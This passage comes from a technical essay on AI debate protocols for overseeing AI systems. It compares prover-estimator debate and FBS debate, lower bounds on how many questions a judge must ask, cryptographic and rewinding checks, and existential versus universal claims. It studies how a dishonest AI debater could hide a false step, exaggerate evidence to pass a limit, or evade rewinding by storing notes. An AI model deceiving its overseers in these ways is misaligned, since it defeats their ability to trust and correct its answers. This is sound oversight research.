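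Theorem 6.2 applies this to training. If the debaters reach an approximate equilibrium with Alice leading, she answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, or more than 95% when ε is 1%. Of the 5ε allowed for errors, 2ε covers questions on which Alice can't answer the parts or her argument is unstable, ε covers the margin η in Bob's estimates, and 2ε covers the debaters' slightly imperfect play.

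The conditions are strict. With ρ = 2 and three splits, Alice must be able to answer all the parts on all but one in 1,600 questions, and her argument must be stable just as often. The debaters must also come within 1/1,600 of a point of their best possible play. These limits are tight because Alice can lose a whole point on a bad question in the last round but earns only 1/16 on a good one. With ten splits, the limit on bad questions falls to about one in 200,000.

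Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns from debates against an opponent who has nearly caught up with her. Li and colleagues regard this kind of equilibrium as much weaker than one in which honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and expect it to be harder to train for. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried it on small language models and found that neither debater learned its role, although they had too little computing power to test deep debates or obfuscated arguments.

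## Can honesty be made to win on every question, and not only on average?

Prover-estimator debate rewards honesty only on average, which doesn't help a judge who wants to know whether one particular answer is right. Li and colleagues propose a simpler protocol, FBS (fractional block sensitivity) debate, that works on each question separately. As in the older protocols, Bob chooses the part that Alice must defend, but he chooses at random, using the weights from the dual linear program.

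Before the debate, everyone agrees on an aggregator, a depth d and an upper limit for ρ. Alice answers the question yes or no, and the debaters then repeat three steps d times:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q parts and says which are true and which are false. The aggregator must turn these answers into the answer she has already given for the claim. Otherwise she loses.
2. Bob works out ρ for her list of answers. If it is above the limit, Alice loses.
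3. Bob picks one part at random, with probability proportional to its dual weight. That part becomes the current claim, and Alice must stand by the answer she gave for it.

The judge then answers the last part, and Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

Suppose Alice again claims that a majority of 99 papers are correct and support a statistical assumption. Everyone has agreed that a paper passes if at least five of nine checks favor it, and the limit for ρ is 4. Alice says that 66 papers pass, so ρ is 3.9 and the debate continues. Bob picks one of the 66. Alice says that seven of its nine checks favor it, so ρ is 7/3, and Bob picks one of those seven for a person to carry out.

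If the claim about the majority is false, at least 17 of the 66 papers fail. If Bob picks one of these, Alice must be wrong about at least three of its seven checks. So in each debate, his chance of reaching a check she got wrong is at least 17/66 × 3/7, or 11%. Over 26 debates, he has a 95% chance of winning at least once, and people carry out 26 checks instead of all 891.

Bob might lie about ρ, so the judge must be able to check his objection. A valid objection has a short proof. If Alice says that exactly 50 papers pass, Bob lists each of them as a separate sensitive block with a weight of 1. The judge can see that changing any one of them would overturn the majority and that the weights add up to 50. For any aggregator, a list of at most q blocks is enough, by a standard fact about linear programs. If ρ is within the limit, no such list exists.

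### Why the protocol works

Completeness is easy to prove. Suppose Alice's claim is true and she answers every part correctly. Her answers then agree with her claim, because an aggregator must give the right result when the answers to the parts are right. If she also has a stable way to split each claim, Bob can't object to the split. Her answer to whichever part he picks is true, and the judge confirms it at the end, so she wins every debate.

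For soundness, suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong. If she breaks a rule, she loses at once. If she doesn't, the parts she got wrong form a sensitive block, because correcting them would reverse the result. The weights in that block add up to at least 1, and the total weight of all the parts is at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrong part with probability at least 1/ρ.

When he does, Alice is again defending a wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. After d levels,

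P(Alice loses) ≥ (1/ρ)^d = ρ^(−d).

Bob doesn't need to know which part is false, because the weights cover every set of mistakes that could have changed the result. If he picks a true part, he loses that debate and learns nothing.

The proof puts no limit on what Alice knows or can compute. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post, Irving expected a stronger Alice to find arguments that the estimator couldn't defend against. In FBS debate, knowing exactly where the flaw is doesn't help her, because she has to commit to her answers before Bob draws a part.

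However, the proof relies on the aggregator. If most of the published papers are correct and support a false assumption, Alice can win with a false claim and 66 true answers. A consistent bias in the judge, which Steiner raised as a problem for prover-estimator debate, causes similar trouble here.

Bob's sampling method is older than AI debate. Li and colleagues point out that his dual weights are essentially what Aaronson called randomized certificate complexity in 2008. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* defines this as the smallest average number of queries that a checker making random choices needs to verify an input. The new protocol applies the same kind of check at every level of a debate.

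### How many debates it takes

One debate is weak evidence. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a dishonest Alice may lose only one debate in 64. Since an honest Alice never loses, the judge can repeat the debate and reject her answer if she loses even once. To catch a false answer with 95% probability, the number of debates needed is

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ρ^(−d)), or roughly 3ρ^d.

With d = 3, this is about 190 debates at ρ = 4 and about 374,000 at ρ = 50. At ρ = 4, it takes only about 146 more debates to make the chance of missing a false answer ten times smaller.

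The debaters' own work matters too. With 99 parts at each of three levels, Alice answers 297 parts per debate, so 190 debates take about 56,000 answers. The full tree has 970,299 leaves. At ρ = 50, she would have to give about 111 million answers, over a hundred times the number of leaves. Writing out the whole tree and using doubly-efficient debate would then be better. Li and colleagues note that this would take only one human answer, though the debaters' work would grow with q^d.

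These figures assume a judge who never makes mistakes. Suppose the judge gets 1% of the final questions wrong, at random. An honest Alice then has only about a 15% chance of winning 190 debates in a row, so the judge has to count her losses instead of rejecting her for a single one. At ρ = 4, an honest Alice loses 1% of debates and a dishonest one at least 2.5%. It takes roughly 800 debates to tell these rates apart with 95% confidence. At ρ = 50, the rates are 1% and 1.0008%, and it would take more than a billion debates. Alice's honest mistakes about the final questions have the same effect.

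### Each question against the average

The table compares the two protocols for arguments with the same ρ and depth.

| | Prover-estimator debate | FBS debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the next part | Alice | Bob, at random |
| What Bob works out | Probabilities for every combination of answers | Weights for the parts, from Alice's answers and the aggregator |
| When Alice's answers are false | Her average reward over the training questions falls | She loses with probability at least ρ^(−d) on each question |
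| When her claim is true and her argument stable | She earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average | She always wins |
| Alice's computing power | Comparable to Bob's | Unlimited |
| Equilibrium | Stackelberg, with Alice leading | Dominant strategies |

In the prover-estimator example with four ranges, Alice could keep winning on the same number if she always picked the last range. In FBS debate, Bob picks each range a quarter of the time. Wherever the factor is and whatever Alice's habits are, he has a 96% chance of catching her at least once in 11 debates about the same number.

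For some purposes, honesty only needs to win on average. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer could use debate to argue that an AI system is safe. The first step is to specify a low-stakes use for the system. If no single mistake can do much harm in that use, the developer mainly needs to know how often the system is wrong.

Average accuracy matters less when one wrong answer could do serious harm. Even when the equilibrium theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantees that Alice is right on 95% of the questions, it doesn't show which answers are wrong. The figure also applies only to the mix of questions used in training. If people later ask mostly the kinds of questions Alice is weak on, she could be wrong much more often.

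FBS debate makes no assumption about how common a question is, so the judge can repeat the debate on any answer that matters.

### What changes in training

A dominant strategy is best whatever the opponent does, so neither debater has to adapt to the other's strategy, whereas Bob must in a Stackelberg equilibrium. Li and colleagues argue that this makes training "much more stable and tractable", but they don't test the claim.

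Some evidence suggests that keeping up with a changing opponent is difficult. In their unsuccessful attempt, Guan and Hou updated the estimator five times for every update to the prover. The estimator's accuracy still stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend, and the prover hardly changed from its starting model. But the models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the estimator was poor at judging claims even before strategy was a factor.

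Training towards a Stackelberg equilibrium may also be feasible. *Prover-verifier games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) presents a method that trains a prover and a verifier in repeated rounds, inspired by a game in which the verifier leads and the prover follows. In prover-estimator debate, the prover leads and the estimator follows.

Bob doesn't need to learn anything in FBS debate. If the aggregator is a fixed rule such as a majority vote, a short program can play his role by computing the weights and drawing a part. Training then involves only Alice, whose opponent never changes.

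This is simpler, but it doesn't use Bob's abilities. Even if he notices that a particular paper looks suspicious, the protocol has him draw at random. If his hunch is right, following it would give him a better chance of winning that debate. His prescribed strategy is therefore dominant only in a loose sense, because it reliably catches a false answer over many debates but isn't his best play in each one. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

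The reward signal is also no stronger than before, because training still needs on the order of ρ^d debates to detect that a dishonest Alice sometimes loses.

A better equilibrium also doesn't help Alice write good arguments. In Guan and Hou's experiments, the parts that the prover proposed often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. In FBS debate, the aggregator should reject such splits and make Alice lose. She would still need to learn to write valid ones, and a model that loses almost every debate gets little guidance on how to do that.

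### What an honest Alice still needs

The worst-case guarantee covers every false answer but not every true one. An honest Alice is sure to win only if she can answer every part and split every claim in a stable way. The limit on ρ can make this hard. If the limit is 4, she must be able to say that at least 66 of the 99 papers pass, which is two-thirds rather than the simple majority the rule requires, because 65 would give a ρ of 4.06.

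Suppose exactly 60 papers pass. The claim is true, but if Alice says 60, ρ is about 5.5, which is over the limit, and she loses every time. If she instead says 66 and lies about six papers, Bob picks one of those six only 9% of the time, so she wins at least 91% of her debates. She would do worse by saying the claim is false. To keep ρ within the limit, she would have to say that at least 66 papers fail when only 39 do, and Bob would pick one of her 27 lies 41% of the time.

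Training would therefore still push the debater towards the right answer, but it would teach her to exaggerate the evidence for it. Developers who also care whether that evidence is accurate should set the limit high enough for the honest version to pass, and run the extra debates this requires.

Bob's calculation can also take a lot of computing time. The dual linear program has one constraint for every sensitive block, and an arbitrary rule may have too many blocks to list. The running time in Li and colleagues' completeness theorem includes Alice's work but not this calculation.

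But Bob doesn't need the best possible weights, because the soundness proof works for any weights that add up to at least 1 in every sensitive block and at most ρ overall. Developers can avoid the problem by allowing only aggregators with known weights, such as votes and thresholds. Simple aggregators don't help in this way in prover-estimator debate, because the bound on Bob's size grows exponentially with the number of parts for any aggregator.

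Depth is harder to handle because the limit on ρ applies to each split separately. Alice can keep a 1,024-step proof within a limit of 4 by splitting it into four parts at each level. If one step is false, Bob's chance of finding it may still be only 1 in 1,024. Catching her with 95% probability would then take about 3,070 debates, three times the number of steps. The judge is safe only if the number of debates grows with ρ^d.

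A single limit can also waste debates. For the earlier claim with ten conditions, each resting on two levels of evidence, the limit has to be 10. Developers who plan for 10 at every level would run about 3,000 debates, although Bob needs only about 450. The proof would still work if they limited the product of the three values instead of each value.

The number of debates needed stays polynomial in the question's length only if ρ is constant and the depth d grows no faster than the logarithm of that length. For a question of n bits with d = log₂ n and ρ = 4, ρ^d is n². With n = 1,000, the tree has about ten levels, and catching a false answer takes about 3 million debates. That is far fewer than the roughly 10²⁰ leaves of a tree with 99 parts per split, but it still means 3 million human answers for one question. With 100 levels, the judge would have to give more than 10⁶⁰ answers, and with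 ten levels and ρ = 1,000, more than 10³⁰. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only ask the judge questions.

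## Can any protocol judge arguments that hang on a single step?

Li and colleagues prove that any protocol that learns about human judgement only by asking questions needs on the order of ρ^d questions. If every step of a long argument must be right, that is about as many questions as there are steps.

Their theorem treats Bob and the judge as a single checker. The checker sees Alice's whole decomposition tree, talks with her as much as it likes, and chooses each question after hearing the earlier answers. Suppose every split in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ at the real answers. Then for any checker that asks m questions, there is an altered set of answers that reverses the truth of Alice's claim, and

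|P(accepts with the real answers) − P(accepts with the altered answers)| ≤ m/ρ^d.

A checker that is right 90% of the time must accept the true claim at least 90% of the time and the false one at most 10%. This 80-point gap requires at least 0.8ρ^d questions, which is about 820 for 1,024 steps that must all be right. For three levels of 99 papers, with a single paper deciding every majority, ρ is 50 and the checker needs at least 100,000 questions. FBS debate needs about 2.3ρ^d questions to be right 90% of the time, less than three times this minimum.

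### How a false step stays hidden

Suppose that all 1,024 steps are right and that the checker asks about 100 of them, chosen by any method. The average chance that it asks about a given step is at most 100/1,024, so there is some step that it asks about less than 10% of the time. Now suppose that only this step is wrong and that Alice says exactly what she said before. The two cases look the same to the checker unless it asks about that step, so its verdict can differ between them less than 10% of the time.

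For other rules, Li and colleagues choose which answers to alter using the weighted sensitive blocks that define fractional block sensitivity. Let R be the total weight of all the blocks. The blocks containing any one question weigh at most 1 together, so a block picked at random in proportion to its weight contains that question with probability at most 1/R. On average, then, the block contains at most m/R of the checker's m questions, and at least one block must be at or below this average. Changing the answers in that block reverses the conclusion, and the checker notices the change with probability at most m/R.

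The remaining step is to show that R is at least ρ^d for the whole tree. At the top split, the checker rarely looks into some set of parts that, if reversed, would reverse the claim. Each of those parts has a similar set among its own parts, and so on down to the judge's questions. Each level divides the checker's chance of noticing the reversal by ρ. Li and colleagues point out that earlier work on query complexity by Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan implies the same ρ^d scaling for trees with independent leaves.

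### What the theorem assumes

The 820 questions include Bob's own predictions of human judgement, so they don't all have to go to people. If the tree is small enough for Bob to predict every answer, he can find the wrong step and the judge needs to ask only one question, as in a debate over a full transcript. The bound matters most when the tree is too big for Bob to search.

The judge's questions must also all be different. Suppose a thousand clauses of a contract are valid only if one definition is clear. If Alice's tree contains the question about that definition a thousand times, the result still depends on a single answer.

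The theorem also fixes the tree, so it applies to one argument for a claim and doesn't rule out a better one. For example, listing intervals is a hopeless way to argue that a large number is prime, but a primality test is short.

The most important assumption is black-box judgement, meaning that any pattern of answers to the judge's questions is possible. This isn't true of arithmetic, where changing whether 7 divides 91 would change other answers too. It isn't quite true of people either, since someone who finds one clause ambiguous will probably find a nearly identical clause ambiguous. A protocol that could exploit such regularities might need fewer questions. Li and colleagues see relaxing this assumption as one way to improve on their protocol.

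### Why the famous proof systems don't help

An older method, questioning a single untrusted machine with no opponent, can settle a very wide range of questions. Computer scientists call this class of questions IP, and a theorem from around 1990 shows that IP = PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The method can expose one mistake among exponentially many steps, which is what judging an argument that hangs on a single step requires.

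The protocol turns yes-or-no answers into polynomials. Suppose there are two questions, numbered 0 and 1, and the right answer to both is "yes", which counts as 1. The straight line through these answers is the constant 1. If the second answer were "no", the line would be 1 − x. The two lines agree only at 0. If the judge does arithmetic modulo 101 and picks one of the 101 points at random, the lines differ there with probability 100/101. At the point 37, for example, the first line equals 1 and the second equals 65.

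The same trick turns a table of 1,024 answers into a polynomial in ten variables. With arithmetic modulo 10,007, changing one answer changes the polynomial's value at 99.9% or more of all points, so checking one random point almost always exposes a single wrong answer.

However, the judge needs to know the right value at that point. If the answers come from a logical formula, he can calculate it by replacing "x and y" with x × y and "not x" with 1 − x. But suppose question 0 is whether the first clause of a contract is ambiguous and question 1 is whether the second is. A lawyer couldn't tell him the value at a point such as 37, because the contract has only two clauses. He could calculate it from the real answers, but in the larger example he would need all 1,024 of them.

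A theorem relativizes if it remains true when everyone involved can consult the same black box, whatever the box contains. Chang and colleagues showed in 1994 that IP = PSPACE doesn't relativize. The 2018 debate theorem does relativize, because the judge evaluates the formula only at true-or-false values. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, whom Chen and colleagues quote, argues that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

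The PCP theorem has the same problem. It shows how to rewrite a proof so that a judge can check it by reading a few randomly chosen bits. Such a check can establish that a conclusion follows from a list of human answers, but not that people would give those answers. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) cites a series of results, including one by Fortnow from 1994, showing that no efficient method can check every computation that consults a black box.

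### Checking one AI system with a random sample

Chen and colleagues accept this limit in their protocols for procedures that tolerate a fraction ε of wrong human answers. The most economical of these works as follows:

1. Alice runs the agreed procedure and records every question to a person, with the answer.
2. She sends the judge a hash of this list, a short digital fingerprint that prevents her from changing the list later.
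3. She gives a cryptographic proof that she knows a list with this fingerprint, and that the procedure ends in "yes" if its answers are right.
4. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, and people answer those questions. If any answer differs from Alice's, she loses.

If the debater's claim is false, more than a fraction ε of her answers must be wrong, and the judge's sample misses all of them less than 14% of the time. When ε is 1%, the judge asks 200 questions. Asking 700 would bring the chance of missing every wrong answer below one in a thousand.

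The table lists the protocols for procedures of this kind.

| Protocol | Further condition | Questions to the judge | Guarantee holds against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 4.1 | No question depends on an earlier answer | Proportional to 1/ε | Any dishonest system |
| Theorem 4.5 | Questions depend on earlier answers, through k levels | About k/ε, up to logarithmic factors | Any dishonest system |
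| Theorem 4.10 (above) | Secure hash functions exist | 2/ε | Systems with limited computing power |
| Rewinding | The judge can restore the system to an earlier state | Proportional to 1/ε | Any system without outside memory |

Guan and colleagues proposed the rewinding protocol. Because Alice is a computer program, the judge can save a copy of her state, ask a question, restore the copy and ask another. Her answers then can't depend on his other questions, much as in cross-examination, so she doesn't need the hash or any other cryptography. This fails if she can store notes somewhere that the judge doesn't reset.

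Guan and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits. In place of human judgement, they used a small classifier that guesses the digit from six pixels, and the computation took a majority vote over many such guesses. For votes of 256 to 67 million guesses, the judge needed only about 76 questions to limit the chance of error to one in a trillion. Such a small sample is enough only if roughly 30% of the answers would have to be wrong to produce a false result, so these votes had wide margins. For the largest computations, Alice needed about 60 times as long as it took to run them directly.

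Whether a procedure tolerates errors depends on the true answers, which the judge doesn't know. Suppose 4,999 of 9,999 papers pass, one short of a majority. Alice can list 5,000 as passing, and a random sample of 200 of the 9,999 papers will miss her one false entry 98% of the time. FBS debate avoids this problem because the limit on ρ forces her to claim a clear majority, which requires many more false entries. A judge with a single AI system could get the same protection by requiring Alice's list to show a clear majority.

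None of this helps with fragile arguments. If 1,000 steps must all be right, ε has to be below 0.1%, and the judge would need over 2,000 questions, more than the 1,000 it takes to check every step. Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy may make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, but they leave open how to make this precise. As with stability, a majority vote on each step protects against people's independent mistakes but doesn't make a dishonest Alice easier to catch.

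### When judgement has a known structure

Chen and colleagues also have a protocol for fragile computations, but it requires the black box, O, to be a low-degree polynomial. Alice encodes all her questions in one polynomial, G, and all the answers in another, F. Honest answers satisfy F(z) = O(G(z)) at every point z. The judge picks a random point u and asks the box a single question, G(u).

If even one answer is false, the two sides are different polynomials and can agree at only a small fraction of the possible points. With a million questions, a box of degree 1,000 and 2¹²⁸ possible points, the probability of missing a false answer is about 3 in 10³⁰. The theorem also relies on a cryptographic assumption, so it holds only against systems with limited computing power. It doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' bound, because changing a polynomial at one point also changes it at others.

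Chen and colleagues propose databases as an application, since a standard construction turns any table of data into a polynomial of this kind. But someone trustworthy has to calculate the polynomial's value at the random point, and that value generally depends on every entry in the table. Human judgement poses a more basic problem, because people can't answer questions at arbitrary points. Li and colleagues think such methods are implausible for people, since using them would essentially require reading the code that produces human judgements.

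Developers can read a neural network's code, however, so they could train one to imitate people and use it as the judge. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* lists cryptographic proofs for the computations of neural networks up to large language models. Such a proof would establish what the network answers, but the developers would still need another reason to believe that people would agree.

### Collecting the answers in advance

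The same paper describes a way to check fragile arguments without an opponent or any algebraic structure. Whoever answers a question attaches to the question and answer a digital signature that anyone can verify but nobody else can forge. Alice collects the signed answers and gives the judge a short proof that they are genuine and lead to her conclusion. The proof works for any procedure, assuming that secure hash functions exist. It avoids the ρ^d bound because the judge can confirm an answer without asking the question again.

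Experts still have to answer every question that Alice asks, so a million-step argument needs a million signed judgements. The protocol saves the judge's time but not the experts'. It makes most sense when the answers already exist or serve many arguments, as with laboratory measurements or official records. An expert can also sign a wrong answer by mistake, which can ruin a fragile argument.

### Formal proof

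Mathematical steps don't need human judgement. If Alice writes her proof in Lean, a computer checks every step, so it doesn't matter how long or fragile the argument is, or whether she is honest. But she has to find a complete proof and write it out in full detail, which may be much harder than being confident that the claim is true.

People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended. The Lean proof about doubly-efficient debate confirms that the judge accepts true and false claims with the stated probabilities, but it models human judgement as a process that gives random answers. No proof checker can determine whether people behave like that. Human readers had to find the faulty step in the 2025 proof about prover-estimator debate, but a proof checker would have rejected it.

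Formal proof can also settle part of an argument. Suppose a claim depends on ten conditions, nine of them mathematical. If Lean establishes those nine, the debate only has to cover the tenth, and ρ for that split falls from 10 to 1. A developer could also prove that a program meets its specification and leave the judge to consider whether the specification is what users need.

### Fragile arguments that still have no method

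None of these approaches works for an argument that is too long to write out, fails if one step is wrong, and needs fresh human judgement at every step. Suppose Alice claims that a contract with 1,000 clauses has no loophole that arises from five of its clauses read together. There are about 8 trillion such combinations, and a lawyer would have to judge whether each one creates a loophole. Lean can't check this, nobody has signed the answers, and a single loophole would make the claim false.

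Strategic plans have the same difficulty. If a negotiator's opponent can reply in 20 ways at each of ten turns, a plan must cover about 10 trillion sequences of replies. Someone has to judge whether each final outcome is acceptable, and a single bad outcome may make the plan fail.

The judge can accept a weaker claim in such cases. If lawyers examine 300 random combinations of clauses and find no loophole, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the combinations contain one. But 1% of 8 trillion combinations is about 80 billion, so this is weak evidence that the contract is safe. Bob may still find a loophole because he has seen similar contracts, though the theorems don't guarantee that he will. If he does, he only has to name the five clauses.

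## Does it matter whether a claim says that something exists or that nothing does?

Alice says that none of about 8 trillion combinations of contract clauses creates a loophole, and Bob can refute her by naming one that does. His claim that a loophole exists is existential, so he can defend it by showing one example. Alice's claim is universal, and any combination she hasn't shown to be harmless could still contain a loophole.

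Suppose a program takes a string of 100 binary digits and returns 1 for exactly one string and 0 for all the others. The debaters can run the program but can't look inside it. If Alice says that it sometimes returns 1 and she knows the string, she can state the string and the judge can check it by running the program once. If she says that it always returns 0, she is lying, but Bob has to find the string to prove it. There are about 10³⁰ strings, so at a billion tries per second he would need about 20 trillion years on average. After a million tries he would almost certainly have seen only zeros, just as he would if Alice were telling the truth.

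Reading the program's code may help Bob. If the code compares the input with a stored string, he can copy that string. But if it computes a cryptographic hash of the input and compares that with a stored value, he won't learn from the code which input matches.

### What each side has to find

Suppose a debater who claims that an example exists must show one, and the judge must otherwise conclude that none exists. The table shows what happens if the judge checks examples correctly.

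| Claim | If it is true, Alice wins | If it is false, Alice loses |
|---|---|---|
| Some x has property P | if she can show such an x | always |
| No x has property P | always | if Bob can find an x with property P |

When the debaters have limited computing power, a true existential claim may lose, which would violate completeness, and a false universal claim may win, which would violate soundness. An opponent with unlimited power would find every counterexample, so the 2018 theorem could treat both kinds of claim alike.

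Brown-Cohen and colleagues use essentially these rules in their 2023 theorem about solutions that Alice supplies. They give the honest Alice the example in advance, so the judge can trust both verdicts. A real Alice has to search for an example, so when she shows none, the judge learns only that her search failed.

How strongly a failed search counts as evidence that nothing exists depends on how good the searcher is. Suppose half of all contracts have a loophole, and a debater who looks for one finds it 80% of the time. If the debater finds nothing, the chance that the contract has a loophole falls from 50% to about 17%. For the program with the hidden string, a failed search leaves the chance almost unchanged.

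The judge also relies on a failed search whenever a debater concedes. The blog post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* starts by assuming that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation that would show a person why it is bad. If Bob concedes, the judge infers that no defeater exists, which is a universal claim. A commenter on the post turns this assumption into a tree of sub-questions, and at many points in the tree the judge has to accept without checking that the best defeater is "none". That is safe if the debaters play perfectly, since a perfect opponent would have found any defeater that existed.

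Debaters with limited computing power need to be able to find defeaters, which is a stronger assumption than that defeaters exist. The post's writer came to a similar view during the discussion. They supposed that a clever enough opponent could find a convincing reply to any claim, even a true one, and that the hope for debate was that good replies are easier to find than misleading ones. Spelling this out made the writer somewhat less confident in debate.

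### A universal claim with a short proof

Alice doesn't always have to examine every case. "97 is prime" is a universal claim, since it says that no number from 2 to 96 divides 97. In 1975, the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has a short certificate. For 97, it consists of the number 5 and the prime factors of 96, which are 2 and 3. The judge divides three powers of 5 by 97 and checks the remainders:

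- 5⁹⁶ leaves 1.
- 5⁴⁸ leaves 96. (The exponent is 96 divided by 2.)
- 5³² leaves 35. (The exponent is 96 divided by 3.)

These remainders show that the powers of 5 first return to a remainder of 1 at the 96th power. If they returned earlier, the first exponent at which they did would divide 96. Every smaller divisor of 96 also divides 48 or 32, so one of the other two remainders would have been 1.

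The first 96 powers of 5 therefore leave 96 different remainders, which must be all the numbers from 1 to 96. So each of these numbers has a multiple that leaves a remainder of 1. A factor of 97 greater than 1 has no such multiple, because it also divides the remainders its multiples leave. Three calculations thus rule out all 95 possible factors.

For a larger prime p, some prime factors of p − 1 may also be large, and each of those needs its own certificate. The total number of certificates stays small because the odd prime factors of p − 1 multiply to at most half of p. A prime with 2,048 binary digits needs fewer than 2,048 certificates.

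Alice may still be unable to write a Pratt certificate showing that p is prime, because she has to factor p − 1 first. A universal claim can have a short proof that nobody knows how to find. This doesn't matter for primality, since Alice can write out the transcript of a polynomial-time test instead.

### Universal claims that may have no short proof

Other universal claims probably have no short proof. For example, if some setting of the variables makes a 300-variable logical formula true, that setting is a 300-bit proof that the formula is satisfiable. If no setting does, the formula is unsatisfiable, and the obvious proof is a table of all 2³⁰⁰ settings, which would have more than 10⁹⁰ rows.

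Many unsatisfiable formulas have much shorter proofs. But theorists can translate any claim in coNP, the class in which every "no" answer has a short certificate, into the claim that a particular formula is unsatisfiable. If every unsatisfiable formula had a short proof that could be checked quickly, so would every true coNP claim, and NP and coNP would be the same class. Most researchers believe they are different. If they are, some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof that can be checked quickly, whatever style of argument Alice uses.

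The number of steps needed to refute a formula can depend heavily on the style of argument. A formula stating that 101 pigeons fit into 100 holes, with at most one pigeon in each, is unsatisfiable because there are more pigeons than holes. In 1985, Armin Haken proved that resolution, a standard method that repeatedly combines two clauses into a new one, needs exponentially many steps to refute formulas of this kind. Methods that can express counting need only polynomially many.

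### Why the 2025 theorem needs proofs on both sides

The main theorem about prover-estimator debate, from 2025 and corrected in 2026, covers only questions whose right answer has a proof that someone could check, whether that answer is yes or no. Alice begins by answering yes or no. If she is honest, she has to defend the right answer by splitting a proof of it into parts, so she needs a proof in either case.

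Suppose Alice correctly claims that no setting of a formula's 300 variables satisfies it. She could split this into two claims, that no setting works with the first variable true and that none works with it false. After splitting on all 300 variables, she reaches single settings that the judge can check. But the tree of claims then has 2³⁰⁰ final parts, and every one must hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues usually assume that the number of final parts is polynomial in the length of the question, which is possible when the claim has a proof of polynomial length.

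The theorem also requires that Alice can answer questions about the proof, which matters in the factoring example. If the question is whether 91 has a factor from 2 to 5, the certificate for a "yes" would be a factor. The correct answer, "no", also has a certificate, which is the factorization 7 × 13 together with certificates that 7 and 13 are prime. This shows that no number from 2 to 5 divides 91. Every claim Alice makes about an interval has a short proof or a short refutation, even for a number hundreds of digits long. But neither debater can find that proof or refutation for such a large number, because they would have to factor it.

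A proof also has to stay the same throughout the debate. Suppose a formula has two clauses, "x" and "not x". Each is satisfiable on its own, but no setting satisfies both. A dishonest Alice who claims the formula is satisfiable could call x true if the debate reaches the first clause and false if it reaches the second. The final step therefore uses cross-examination. A fresh copy of Alice has to give the same value of x for both clauses, so one clause fails.

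### Choosing the argument

"91 is composite" is an existential claim, since it says that some number between 1 and 91 divides 91. A debater can prove it by showing the factor 7, or by showing that 91 fails Fermat's test, which proves that a factor exists without producing one. The second kind of proof stays short even when finding a factor would take too much computation. So an honest debater can sometimes defend an existential claim without an example.

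This also shows why it matters who chooses the argument. When Alice argues by dividing the possible factors into intervals, Bob has to look for a factor. If he could instead defend the claim that the number is composite, he would write out the test, and Alice could find no mistake in it.

But a dishonest Bob would also want to change the subject. In the discussion of *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, one participant imagines a player who breaks down 2 + 2 = 4 into simple sums. The opponent says the answer is 5, gives a separate argument for it, and insists the first player must have made a mistake somewhere. If the debate follows the opponent's argument, it may never reach the contradiction. Another participant suggests exploring both players' arguments, which only doubles the work.

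In the factoring example, both arguments could then survive, because the judge would find no factor in the final interval and Alice would find no error in Bob's test. Barnes and Christiano would give the test more weight, since Alice could find any mistake in it. The judge therefore also needs a rule about which arguments count, such as a limit on transcript length or on ρ.

### The values of ρ for "some" and "all"

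The formula for threshold rules gives ρ = 1 for a true claim that at least one of q parts is true, and ρ = q for a true claim that all q parts are true.

The values swap when the claims are false. If no part is true, an honest Alice who says so is making a claim about all q parts, so ρ is q. If not every part is true, an honest Alice who says so only has to point to the ones that fail, so ρ is 1.

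The table shows the consequences for 99 parts in Li and colleagues' protocol, where ρ depends on what Alice says about the parts.

| Alice's claim | What she says about the parts | ρ | Bob's chance of picking a wrong answer if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some part is true | One or more are true | 1 | 100% |
| No part is true | All 99 are false | 99 | At least 1 in 99 |
| Every part is true | All 99 are true | 99 | At least 1 in 99 |
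| Some part is false | One or more are false | 1 | 100% |

If Alice falsely claims that some part is true, every part she could name is false, so it doesn't matter which one Bob picks. This holds at any depth. If the claim at each of ten levels is only that some part is true, ρ¹⁰ is still 1, and one debate is enough to catch the lie.

Another advantage of existential claims is that Alice doesn't need a complete list. She needs only one study to show that some study has found a side effect, but to show that none has, she must convince the judge that her list contains every relevant study. If she leaves out the one that found the side effect, her conclusion is false even though all her answers may be correct.

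### Claims that mix the two

Many practical claims combine "all" and "some". Suppose Alice says that for each of 1,000 ways to attack a computer network, at least one of five defenses works. Bob picks an attack, and ρ for this step is 1,000. Alice names a defense that stops it, and ρ for this step is 1. The product of the two is 1,000, although the tree has 5,000 final parts.

If Alice instead says that some attack gets past all five defenses, she names the attack and Bob picks a defense, so the product is only 5. This denial is much easier to debate than the original claim, if Alice knows of such an attack.

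When there are too many attacks to list, neither answer has an obvious certificate. Proving a "yes" requires a response to every attack, and proving a "no" requires an attack and a proof that no response to it works. Sometimes a single rule gives a response to every attack. For example, in one game, two players take turns placing coins on a round table without overlapping, and a player who has no room loses. The player who goes first can always win by starting in the center and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the opposite side.

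### Weakening "never" to "rarely"

If Alice can't prove that something never happens, she can claim that it happens in at most 1% of cases. For N cases, this means that at least 0.99N must be free of the problem. If she says that all of them are, then

ρ = N/(0.01N + 1),

which is always below 100. With 10,000 cases it is about 99, compared with 10,000 for the original claim, and with a trillion cases it is still only about 100. If Alice admits that 0.5% of cases have the problem, ρ rises to about 199, because it now takes fewer mistakes to make her claim false.

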